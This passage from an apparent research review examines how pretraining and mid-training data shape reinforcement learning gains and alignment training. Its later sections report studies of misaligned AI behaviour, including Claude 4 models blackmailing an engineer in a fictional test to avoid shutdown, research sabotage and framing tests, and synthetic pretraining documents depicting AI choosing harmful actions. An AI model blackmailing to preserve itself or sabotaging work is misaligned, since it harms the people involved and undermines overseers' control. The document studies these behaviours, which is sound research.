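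- RL on problems with 17–20 operations failed, because the reward stayed at zero throughout.

The third result is the clearest case of RL improving a model indirectly. The model couldn't learn from the hardest problems, but it got better at them by training on slightly easier ones. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to choose RL problems that the model fails on the first try but solves within many attempts, and to choose new ones as it improves.

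The same RL helped more when the pretraining data included a larger share of harder problems. When problems with 8–10 operations made up 0.1% of the data, RL added 5.9 points to pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations. It added 22.1 points when they made up 20%, and 25.8 points at 50%. The gain from RL therefore depended on the pretraining data. It mostly rose as the share of harder problems increased, although the paper concludes that RL adds less as pretraining becomes more thorough.

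Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy on the 15–20 range from 5.6% to between 9.0% and 9.9%.

### How little exposure is enough

A second experiment tested whether RL could transfer a skill to an unfamiliar setting. Pretraining included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems appeared only in their simplest, two-operation form and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every level of difficulty.

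With 0% or 0.1% exposure to school problems, RL failed to transfer the skill from zoo problems to school problems. With 1% exposure, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The model needed some familiarity with how school problems are worded before RL could extend the skill to them.

When the pretraining data included school problems of every difficulty, 0.1% was enough, so 1% is not a general threshold. The skill then transferred even if RL used no school problems. But for a model pretrained with 1% simple school problems, RL data with at most 1% school problems brought little transfer, while 10% raised pass@128 by more than 76 points.

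### Splitting a budget between mid-training and RL

Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways to use a fixed amount of compute after pretraining: mid-training on worked solutions to problems with 11–14 operations, RL on problems in the same range, or both in turn. In each case, a fifth of the material came from the easier pretraining range, to prevent forgetting.

To put the two on one scale, they counted operations. Mid-training takes the usual 6 operations per parameter for each token. RL takes 2 to generate a token, 2 to run a reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far, and 6 to train, or 10 in total. One RL token therefore costs as much as 10/6 mid-training tokens, and a run with N problems, r attempts per problem and L tokens per attempt costs the equivalent of

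T = (5/3) · N · r · L

mid-training tokens. The team tested budgets from about 1 billion to 20 billion tokens.

| What the developer wants | Best share of the budget for RL |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt, 11–14 operations | 20% |
| Accuracy with one attempt, 15–20 operations | 80% |
| Pass@128, 15–20 operations, budget of 4.2 billion tokens | 80% |
| Pass@128, 15–20 operations, budget of 8.4 billion tokens or more | 100% |

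Mid-training helped more on problems close to the mid-training examples, and reinforcement learning helped more on problems further from them. Combining the two gave higher single-attempt accuracy than using either alone.

The conversion between the two is rough. The formula assumes that every attempt uses 2,048 tokens, the maximum, although responses in the team's other runs averaged around 300, so it probably overstates the compute RL uses. It also counts operations rather than time, so it misses that generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does, as Olmo 3's RL run showed. Researchers have also studied how to divide compute in models that play chess.

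### What such small models can show

Nobody can be sure whether a skill was missing from the pretraining data of a model trained on web text. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a synthetic corpus, so their experiments are good evidence that RL can extend what a model can do, and that the same RL can succeed or fail depending on a small part of the pretraining data.

These experiments are poor evidence about amounts of data. One percent of their corpus was 100 million tokens, while 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining would be 55 billion, and the experiments don't show whether the share or the number of tokens matters. A model trained on the web has also learned about many related topics that could substitute for a missing one, whereas the small model had learned only three kinds of story. All the problems were arithmetic with a single checkable answer, so the results aren't direct evidence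 about open-ended writing or conduct.

### Random rewards and remembered answers

RL results also vary with the family of the base model. Qwen models usually respond better than Llama models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning performed comparably to stronger Qwen models after RL. Part of the difference therefore seems to come from the data each family was trained on before RL.

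Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may not depend on correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when researchers rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a 2025 mathematics competition.

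Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the basic updates should cancel out on average. One explanation for the gains from training on them is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to within 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping may therefore favor habits the model already has, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in code. The review also cites work that finds this bias too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model.

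Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or OLMo.

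The starting score can also be misleadingly low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, so part of a reported gain may come from recovering from an unsuitable prompt. The instruction-tuned version gained very little from random rewards.

Contamination can't explain all the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts that asked it to solve a mathematics problem but had only random tokens in place of the problem. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The model can't have learned mathematics from such prompts, so the training must have made existing knowledge easier to use. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in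 which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

These findings weaken any claim about RL that rests on Qwen models and older mathematics tests. That includes skeptics' claims, because a base model that has memorized the answers will look strong when given 256 attempts. But Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing curves with Llama, and on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, so memorization is unlikely to explain their whole result.

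### When RL only brings out what is there

Part of the dispute is about words. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so no solution is completely absent from a base model. If RL raises a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, one researcher can say the solution was already there, and another can say the model has learned to solve the problem. For anyone using the model, the second description is closer to the truth, since no one would generate and check 100,000 answers to each question.

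The claim that RL only brings out abilities the pretrained model already has holds well for short RL runs on problems like those in the pretraining data. RL can still be very useful in those cases. In the Omni-MATH experiment, it nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy on new problems.

The claim fails when a model knows the separate steps and trains on problems that require combining them, provided it sometimes succeeds or earns partial credit. It can then learn to solve problems that its base model almost never solved. If the model doesn't know the steps, RL helps little, and the developer has to supply them through pretraining, mid-training or a stronger model's answers.

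## Dividing compute between pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed compute budget can spend more of it on pretraining, which gives reinforcement learning (RL) a better model to start from, or more on RL. The best split depends on how quickly the final score rises with each kind of compute. Researchers have had scaling laws for pretraining since 2020, but comparable work on RL began only recently.

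### How scores rise with RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The share of held-out problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (R\_max − R₀) / (1 + (C\_mid/C)^s)

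R₀ is the score before RL, and R\_max is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited RL compute. C\_mid is the compute at which RL has produced half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. When the team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

The ceiling depends partly on the RL recipe. In the team's basic recipe, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this change from their finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so an ablation on that recipe alone would have made the change look unimportant. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling.

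The starting model also matters. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, beat the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. But Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to a single base model, so their law can't predict how much RL would gain from more pretraining.

### A full training pipeline for chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and RL together. Doing this with large language models would have been too expensive, so they trained small models to play chess. The models read games as text, with a vocabulary of just 81 tokens and four tokens per move.

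The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, using ordinary next-token prediction on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. For SFT, they built reasoning traces for chess puzzles. A pretrained model generated several possible continuations from each position, and the team wrote these out one after another. Each trace ended with the best continuation, which a chess engine usually chose.

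RL then used about 62,000 puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. To prevent contamination, the team removed every pretraining game that contained a position used in the puzzles.

The RL experiments covered four of the ten model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and started from models with different amounts of pretraining, for a total of 36 runs. The team measured compute in operations, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did in their arithmetic experiments.

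### Deriving a joint law

Most of the runs ended before their scores leveled off, so Shen and colleagues couldn't estimate the ceiling reliably. They instead used the fact that a short stretch of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. If x is log₁₀ C and x\_ref is a chosen reference point, then close to that point

R(x) ≈ R(x\_ref) + R′(x\_ref) · (x − x\_ref)

Differentiating the sigmoid law gives the slope:

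R′ = s · ln 10 · (R − R₀)/(R\_max − R₀) · (R\_max − R)

The slope is small when R is close to R₀ and again near the ceiling, and it is greatest halfway between them. In the straight middle stretch, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same number of points.

The next step was to predict the height and slope of each line from the model's pretraining. The result is the joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C\_RL − log₁₀ C\_ref)

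L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C\_RL is the compute spent on RL. f(L) is the score the model reaches with the reference amount of RL compute, C\_ref, and it rises as the loss falls. g(N, T) is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Pretraining therefore affects both the score at C\_ref and the gain from additional RL compute.

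Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model has f = 30 points and g = 4, and that pretraining the same model on ten times as many tokens raises f to 38 points and g to 6.

| Invented example | Reference RL compute | Ten times as much RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker base model | 30 | 34 |
| Better base model | 38 | 44 |

Ten times more RL adds 4 points to the weaker model, while switching to the better base model adds 8 points without any extra RL. Doing both adds 14, because the better model gains 6 points from the extra RL.

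This comparison leaves out cost. Ten times more pretraining is usually far more expensive than ten times more RL, because pretraining starts from a much larger budget. If a tenfold increase in pretraining adds p points and a tenfold increase in RL adds g, the gain per operation is proportional to p divided by the pretraining budget, or g divided by the RL budget. The best split makes these equal, which gives RL a share of

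g / (p + g)

For the weaker model, this is 4/(8 + 4), or a third of the compute. The formula holds only near the reference point and for a model of fixed size, but it suggests why the best share changes with the budget. As pretraining continues, the loss approaches its minimum and p shrinks, while g grows, and both changes favor RL.

### How much of the budget should go to RL

In the chess runs, models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL. The absolute rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at a reference compute of 10¹⁶ operations and 0.99 at 10²⁰. At 10²⁰ operations, the fitted curve predicts that reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the score from about 14% to 24%.

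The correlation of 0.99 relies partly on extrapolation. With at most 5,000 RL steps and a limit of 3,072 tokens per response, the 20-million-parameter models can't have used much more than 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, so their scores at 10²⁰ operations come from extending the fitted lines.

The slope, which is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute, was harder to predict. It rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and model size had a weaker effect. Ten times more pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

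Shen and colleagues combined the joint law with a Chinchilla-style law for chess and searched for the best use of each total compute budget. RL's best share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was best. Splits near the optimum gave almost the same score, so the upward trend is better supported than the exact percentages. The measured results for the 20-million-parameter model alone showed a wider range, from 5% to 32%. In the arithmetic study, RL's best share reached 80% or more for hard problems, but that budget covered only mid-training and RL.

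These shares apply when the model gets one attempt at each puzzle. When the team allowed 16 attempts, RL barely improved the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often a better use of compute in that case. A developer who plans to generate many answers and check them would therefore want a different split from one who needs the first answer to be right.

### What happened to individual moves

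Using chess also let the researchers see how RL changed the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three, while on harder puzzles it more often raised that of correct moves that had started below 5%.

In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability across many moves but left the right one unlikely. Over 750 steps of RL, the right move became the most likely, but another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

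RL also reinforced mistakes. On harder puzzles, it increasingly raised the probability of the model's most likely wrong move, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This helps explain why scores with one attempt rose while scores with 16 attempts hardly changed: the model became more likely to solve some puzzles and less likely to solve others.

If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, raising all the old probabilities to the same power and rescaling them would roughly reproduce the new ones. For a 50-million-parameter model, this closed just 17% of the gap between the old and new probabilities after 750 steps. The reasoning traces also covered more moves and better ones, but they didn't extend further ahead, and the models still did poorly on lines longer than five moves.

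*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a language model, Qwen3-14B, by comparing its solutions before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the solutions after RL used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 attempts. A rare strategy could easily be missing from 16 attempts, so this doesn't prove that RL created new strategies.

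### From chess to language models

Shen and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and took 14 versions from different points in the run, starting at 10 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining tokens improved faster.

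This is encouraging, but it tests less than the chess experiment did. All 14 versions had the same number of parameters and came from one run, so more tokens always meant lower loss, and the effect of tokens can't be separated from the effect of loss.

The chess percentages probably don't apply to language models. In the team's fits, the penalty for limited data shrank much faster in chess, with an exponent of 0.68 compared with about 0.28 for language. Chess also has exact answers and requires no knowledge of the world. A setup error may have affected the results too, because the models didn't get the intended adjustment for longer text during SFT. Correcting this improved the small models in particular.

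The law is fairly accurate within the range it was fitted to. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from the other 35, the typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the typical error rose to 4.8 points. Predictions for models much larger than 680 million parameters could be further off.

A straight line must also fail eventually, since no score can pass 100%. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs with Qwen3-14B, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run that combined mathematics and code began to level off, and the line overestimated its scores by a growing margin. Forecasts were also less reliable on coding and planning tests than on mathematics.

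### Mid-training as a repair

A developer with a weak base model can try mid-training before RL, which takes much less compute than pretraining again. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this on Llama, a model family that usually responds worse to RL than Qwen.

Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B first received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. Qwen improved on every kind of test, and its answers gradually grew longer. Llama improved little and got worse on GSM8K. It tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

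Wang and colleagues then trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text before RL, comparing two versions of a corpus called MegaMath-Web-Pro with a rival, FineMath-4plus. Before RL, the MegaMath models did only slightly better. After RL, they had improved substantially, while the FineMath model had gained little and still repeated itself. A developer who compared the corpora only before RL could have missed most of the difference.

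Replacing a tenth of the web text with long worked solutions raised scores further but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in performance. Short solutions helped only when the mix also included a small amount of instruction data.

The full recipe used 200 billion tokens of general mid-training and another 20 billion tokens focused on worked reasoning. After RL, the Llama models performed about as well on mathematics as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. More training could therefore close the gap between the two families, although 220 billion tokens is a lot for a 3-billion-parameter model. This result covers only mathematics, so the models may still differ in other subjects.

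### How much mid-training adds and what it costs

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Each model was mid-trained on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and conversation, which raised mathematics scores by 15 to 40 points and coding scores by 5 to 12. Mid-training followed by RL raised the average over six reasoning tests from below 12 to between 29 and 42. RL alone helped most of the models far less, and their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed near zero.

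The contribution of each stage varied between models. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems that three models solved after each stage.

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 16.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 43.1 | 64.6 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 66.6 | 61.6 | 83.0 |

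Mid-training accounted for 94% of Granite's total gain and 65% of Llama's. Nemotron-H, which was already good at these problems, lost 5 points in mid-training and then gained 21 in RL. Any gain during RL that was due to mid-training counts here as RL's contribution.

Some of the early gains may come from the model writing longer answers. Granite's average response grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 during mid-training, and a model that works through a problem can show skills that would not be visible in a short answer.

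The mid-training data mix mattered more than the RL data mix. When mid-training included science, RL raised GPQA scores by 17 to 28 points. Changing the subjects in RL moved the overall average by less than 2 points. However, Granite's original GPQA score was 22.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of the improvement could come from giving answers in a usable form.

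Runwal and colleagues report that mid-training preserved general abilities, which is true of the averages, but scores on some tests fell. On one set of six general tests, Granite averaged 66.2 before mid-training and 66.5 after. That set includes GSM8K, where its score rose by 18 points. On the other five tests, its average fell from 68.1 to 64.9, with losses of about 5 points each on TruthfulQA and two common-sense tests.

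In a 3-billion-parameter Granite model, mid-training also seemed to work best after the stage that extends the context window. The model solved 77% of MATH-500 problems with this order, compared with 62–66% when mid-training came earlier. But the model had already had more training by the later starting point, so the experiment doesn't show that the order caused the improvement.

### RL as part of mid-training

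Mid-training can include RL as well as next-token prediction. The RLP method rewarded reasoning that made the next token more probable, while *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) rewarded longer continuations.

First, gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model than Llama-3-8B, inserted short "thoughts" into ordinary web and mathematics text. Llama-3-8B then trained on this text with next-token prediction. In the RL stage, Llama-3-8B read the beginning of a passage, wrote its own thoughts and continued the passage. gpt-oss-120b judged whether the continuation matched the real one closely enough to earn a reward.

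All the versions could then go through the same final RL on mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on five tests, four in mathematics and one in science.

| Mid-training of Llama-3-8B | Tokens | Before final RL | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| Original text | 10.5 billion | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Text with thoughts | 10.5 billion | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Text with thoughts, then RL | 11 billion | 33.9 | 38.4 |

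Adding thoughts to the text more than doubled the final score for the same number of tokens. It also increased the gain from the final RL to 12.6 points, compared with 7.2 without mid-training.

The gains from mid-training and final RL don't compound in Tan and colleagues' full method, although the researchers say they do. After mid-training that included RL, the final RL stage added only 4.5 points, less than it added to the base model without mid-training. This is probably because the earlier RL had already taught the model much of what the final stage would have. The model still finished with the highest score.

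A stronger model produced both the thoughts and the judgments, so some of the gain comes from distillation. A model without such a teacher might improve less.

The benefit was also much smaller for a strong base model. On the same five tests, before any final RL, Qwen3-8B averaged 59.0 without mid-training. Mid-training on text with thoughts lowered its average to 42.9, and RL during mid-training brought it back to 59.5. This result and Nemotron-H's drop in *PRISM* suggest that mid-training on such data mainly helps models that have seen too little worked reasoning. It can disrupt skills that other models already have.

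### Whether the ceiling is fixed

*PRISM* used only 27 billion tokens for mid-training, about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, yet this enabled models that RL had barely improved to gain steadily from it. This is strong evidence that the original pretraining doesn't permanently limit how much RL can improve reasoning skills.

The evidence fits a weaker claim, that the success of RL depends on the model it starts from. Most mid-training in these studies was next-token prediction on selected text, much of it written by stronger models, and it changed the starting model by supplying material that pretraining had lacked. In that sense, the stage that decides whether RL succeeds shifted from pretraining to mid-training, but RL still depended just as much on the training before it.

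The chess experiments gave a similar result. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained with RL for long enough to estimate a ceiling, which ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles and was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The ceiling also depends on the RL recipe, so it is a property of the model and training method together.

None of these studies shows that a developer could skip broad pretraining. All the mid-trained language models began as general base models with a wide knowledge of text, and the *PRISM* mix included general web pages to preserve that knowledge. The studies also tested the repair mostly on mathematics, code and science, where stronger models can supply many worked examples. Mid-training for conduct uses different data, so it needs separate evidence.

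### How laboratories divide their compute

Few developers publish enough information to calculate how they divide their compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. For the first release of Olmo 3, RL took about 2.7% as much GPU time as pretraining, and mid-training took 3.7%. The later extension raised the RL figure to about 14%.

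Other companies have disclosed how much their RL compute grew, but not its share of total training compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI reported a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If R1-Zero had used ten times as much RL compute with the same pretraining, RL would have made up about 27% of the two stages' combined compute. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so they may be a poor guide to how laboratories divide their compute now.

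RL's share of GPU time is also larger than its share of operations, because generating text is slow. The 20–28% range from the chess study counts operations, so a laboratory that spent a quarter of its GPU time on RL would be below that range or near its lower end.

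## How far alignment training depends on pretraining data

Mid-training can repair a base model that reasons badly, but the experiments that showed this tested mathematics, code and science, and the result may not extend to conduct. Developers might be able to teach honesty and restraint to any capable base model, in which case pretraining data would matter little for alignment. Alternatively, pretraining text may give the model expectations about how an AI behaves that later training only partly replaces.

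### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 examples to produce LIMA, a strong instruction-following assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. "Alignment" here means post-training in general.

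Critics replied that on many tasks a model keeps improving long after the first thousand examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame the dispute on vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and offer a measure instead:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

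The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Under the hypothesis, many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest working program, so the team searched for short programs that worked and reported their lengths as upper bounds.

The pretrained models initially scored below 30% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed much longer programs to reach its highest scores, about 600 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made almost no difference.

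These results partly support the hypothesis. Post-training made abilities far easier to use, but it also raised the best mathematics score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. That gain is hard to describe as a change of format. The post-training data included the training sets for both tests.

A small amount of information can still make a large difference to behavior. For example, whether a model prioritizes its user's instructions or its own score is close to a one-bit choice, which would be tiny by the measure.

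*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a narrower definition, counting as superficial only what a base model gains when training changes its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Those gains were enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but not for GSM8K or TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the definition to the last layer, and they found shorter programs that did better on GSM8K.

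Refusing harmful requests may therefore be among the shallower things alignment training teaches. But a test of refusals doesn't show how a model behaves when it works alone with software tools and has a chance to cheat.

### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains a lot of discussion of AI, much of it about machines that deceive or rebel. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model behave worse. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, and varied only the material about AI.

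One model was pretrained on the ordinary text. Another was pretrained on the same text after a filter removed the 9.3% of it that came from documents about AI or hostile artificial minds. The remaining two were pretrained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. In one set, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose the harmful action, while in the other they considered the harmful action but chose the good one.

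The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The team wrote synthetic documents to match the questions drawn from articles, but none for those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
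| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing randomly between two options gives 50%, so the ordinary model and the one trained on misaligned examples both scored close to chance on the article questions. This is weak evidence that bad examples cause harm, and the apparent harm disappeared on the textbook questions. Good examples had a much clearer benefit, which was almost as large on questions with no matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

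All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe. The SFT data included about 150,000 safety examples. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with aligned examples chose it 9% of the time.

The ordinary base model scored 45%. Post-training and the prompt together lowered this to 34%, and the aligned documents lowered it to 9% with or without post-training. Dividing the 36-point drop by the Shapley rule gives a rough split of 30.5 points for the documents and 5.5 for post-training. The comparison favors the documents, though, because they dealt with deception and power-seeking, as the test did, while the post-training examples dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language. A post-training set aimed at the risks in the test could have changed the split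 considerably.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in mid-training, or only in a short run after it. This took about 500 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount used when the documents were included throughout. Adding them late changed the base models most. After post-training, the model trained with documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them only at the end. For a developer with a finished base model, adding the text late is far cheaper and works almost as well on this test.

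Capability fell slightly, with average scores on seven benchmarks dropping from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model trained with documents throughout lost 11 points on each of two tests, one of easy science questions and one of physical common sense, and the late versions lost 6 points on MMLU. Each model was trained only once, so some of these drops could be due to chance.

### What filtering removes and what it leaves

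Filtering pretraining data can limit a model's knowledge or change how it tends to act, and the evidence is better for limiting knowledge. According to Tice and colleagues, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that strict filtering can leave a model with very little knowledge of chosen technical topics. A model can't reveal how to make a weapon if it never learned how, but one trained to refuse may still contain that knowledge.

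Program length can be used to measure the information a model holds about a dangerous task. The measure is C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), or how much shorter the program for the task can be when the model is available. Refusal training may barely reduce this difference for anyone who can change the parameters. Filtering the pretraining data aims to make it small, so that an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to judge whether a model's parameters are safe to release, but they haven't measured it for a dangerous task. Filtering also doesn't protect against someone who already has the removed text and enough compute to train on it.

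Removing bad examples from the pretraining data improved conduct less than adding good ones. The base model trained on filtered data still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the article questions. That data contained almost nothing about AI systems in difficult situations, so the model had learned little that applied when a question described one.

Misaligned documents in pretraining can even help. After post-training, the model pretrained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues compare this with a 2025 result from Kenneth Li and colleagues, in which toxic text in pretraining made toxic behavior easier to correct later. A model that has seen plenty of toxic text may represent it as a distinct category, which later training can then suppress. The benefit depends on timing, because misaligned documents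 inserted late in base training raised misalignment after post-training.

Developers who keep such text can also give it context, as Pratyush Maini and colleagues did in 2025 by paraphrasing undesirable material. The paraphrased text still conveys that harmful behavior exists but presents it differently.

### Teaching the reasons as well as the behavior

Mid-training lets developers explain the behavior they want before they demonstrate it. In model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, a model trains on documents about its developer's written rules and then on examples of the desired behavior. Examples alone are often consistent with several motives. A model that turns down a bribe might value honesty or might just expect to get caught, and the documents are meant to determine which motive it learns.

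*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes related work at Anthropic on Claude 4 models, which had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The team thinks this happened mainly because safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model had to act as an agent with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

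The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data to see which late-stage training worked best. They averaged each version's misalignment rate over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
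| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two training sets show the same good behavior, so most of the difference between 15% and 3% comes from how the answers explain that behavior. Data quality matters during alignment training as well as before it. For the advice data, a model wrote each answer and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%.

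The advice data also did better outside these three tests. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests lowered their scores without a matching improvement on a broader automated audit. A developer who looked only at the tests could easily have thought the problem was solved.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the base model's expectations by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, followed by ordinary chat examples. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The advantage lasted through RL on harmlessness tasks. This shows that such documents can improve conduct, but not that science fiction caused the original failure, since good examples could help whatever the cause.

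### Effects that fade after reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported less encouraging results. The researchers took a base model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, and another on the same amount of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step. The researchers then trained all three with SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

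On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. On most tests of open conversation, the aligned and misaligned documents had about the same effect, and the models trained on either set did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three averages were not significantly different. The documents may mainly have made the topic of misalignment more prominent, whichever choice the AI characters made. General capability was about the same in all three models.

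Anthropic's and OpenAI's results may be compatible. Anthropic wrote documents about one character and its reasons, then used RL that rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about many AI systems, then used RL that rewarded correct answers. The gains from such documents could easily survive RL that reinforces them but fade under RL that doesn't. OpenAI's documents also made up the whole mid-training mix, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

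### A small amount of conflicting data

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training contradicts the mid-training documents. Their models had 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters and were mid-trained on up to 1 billion tokens. In an invented world, the model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can either follow a charter with rules about fairness and qualifications or pick the cheapest crew.

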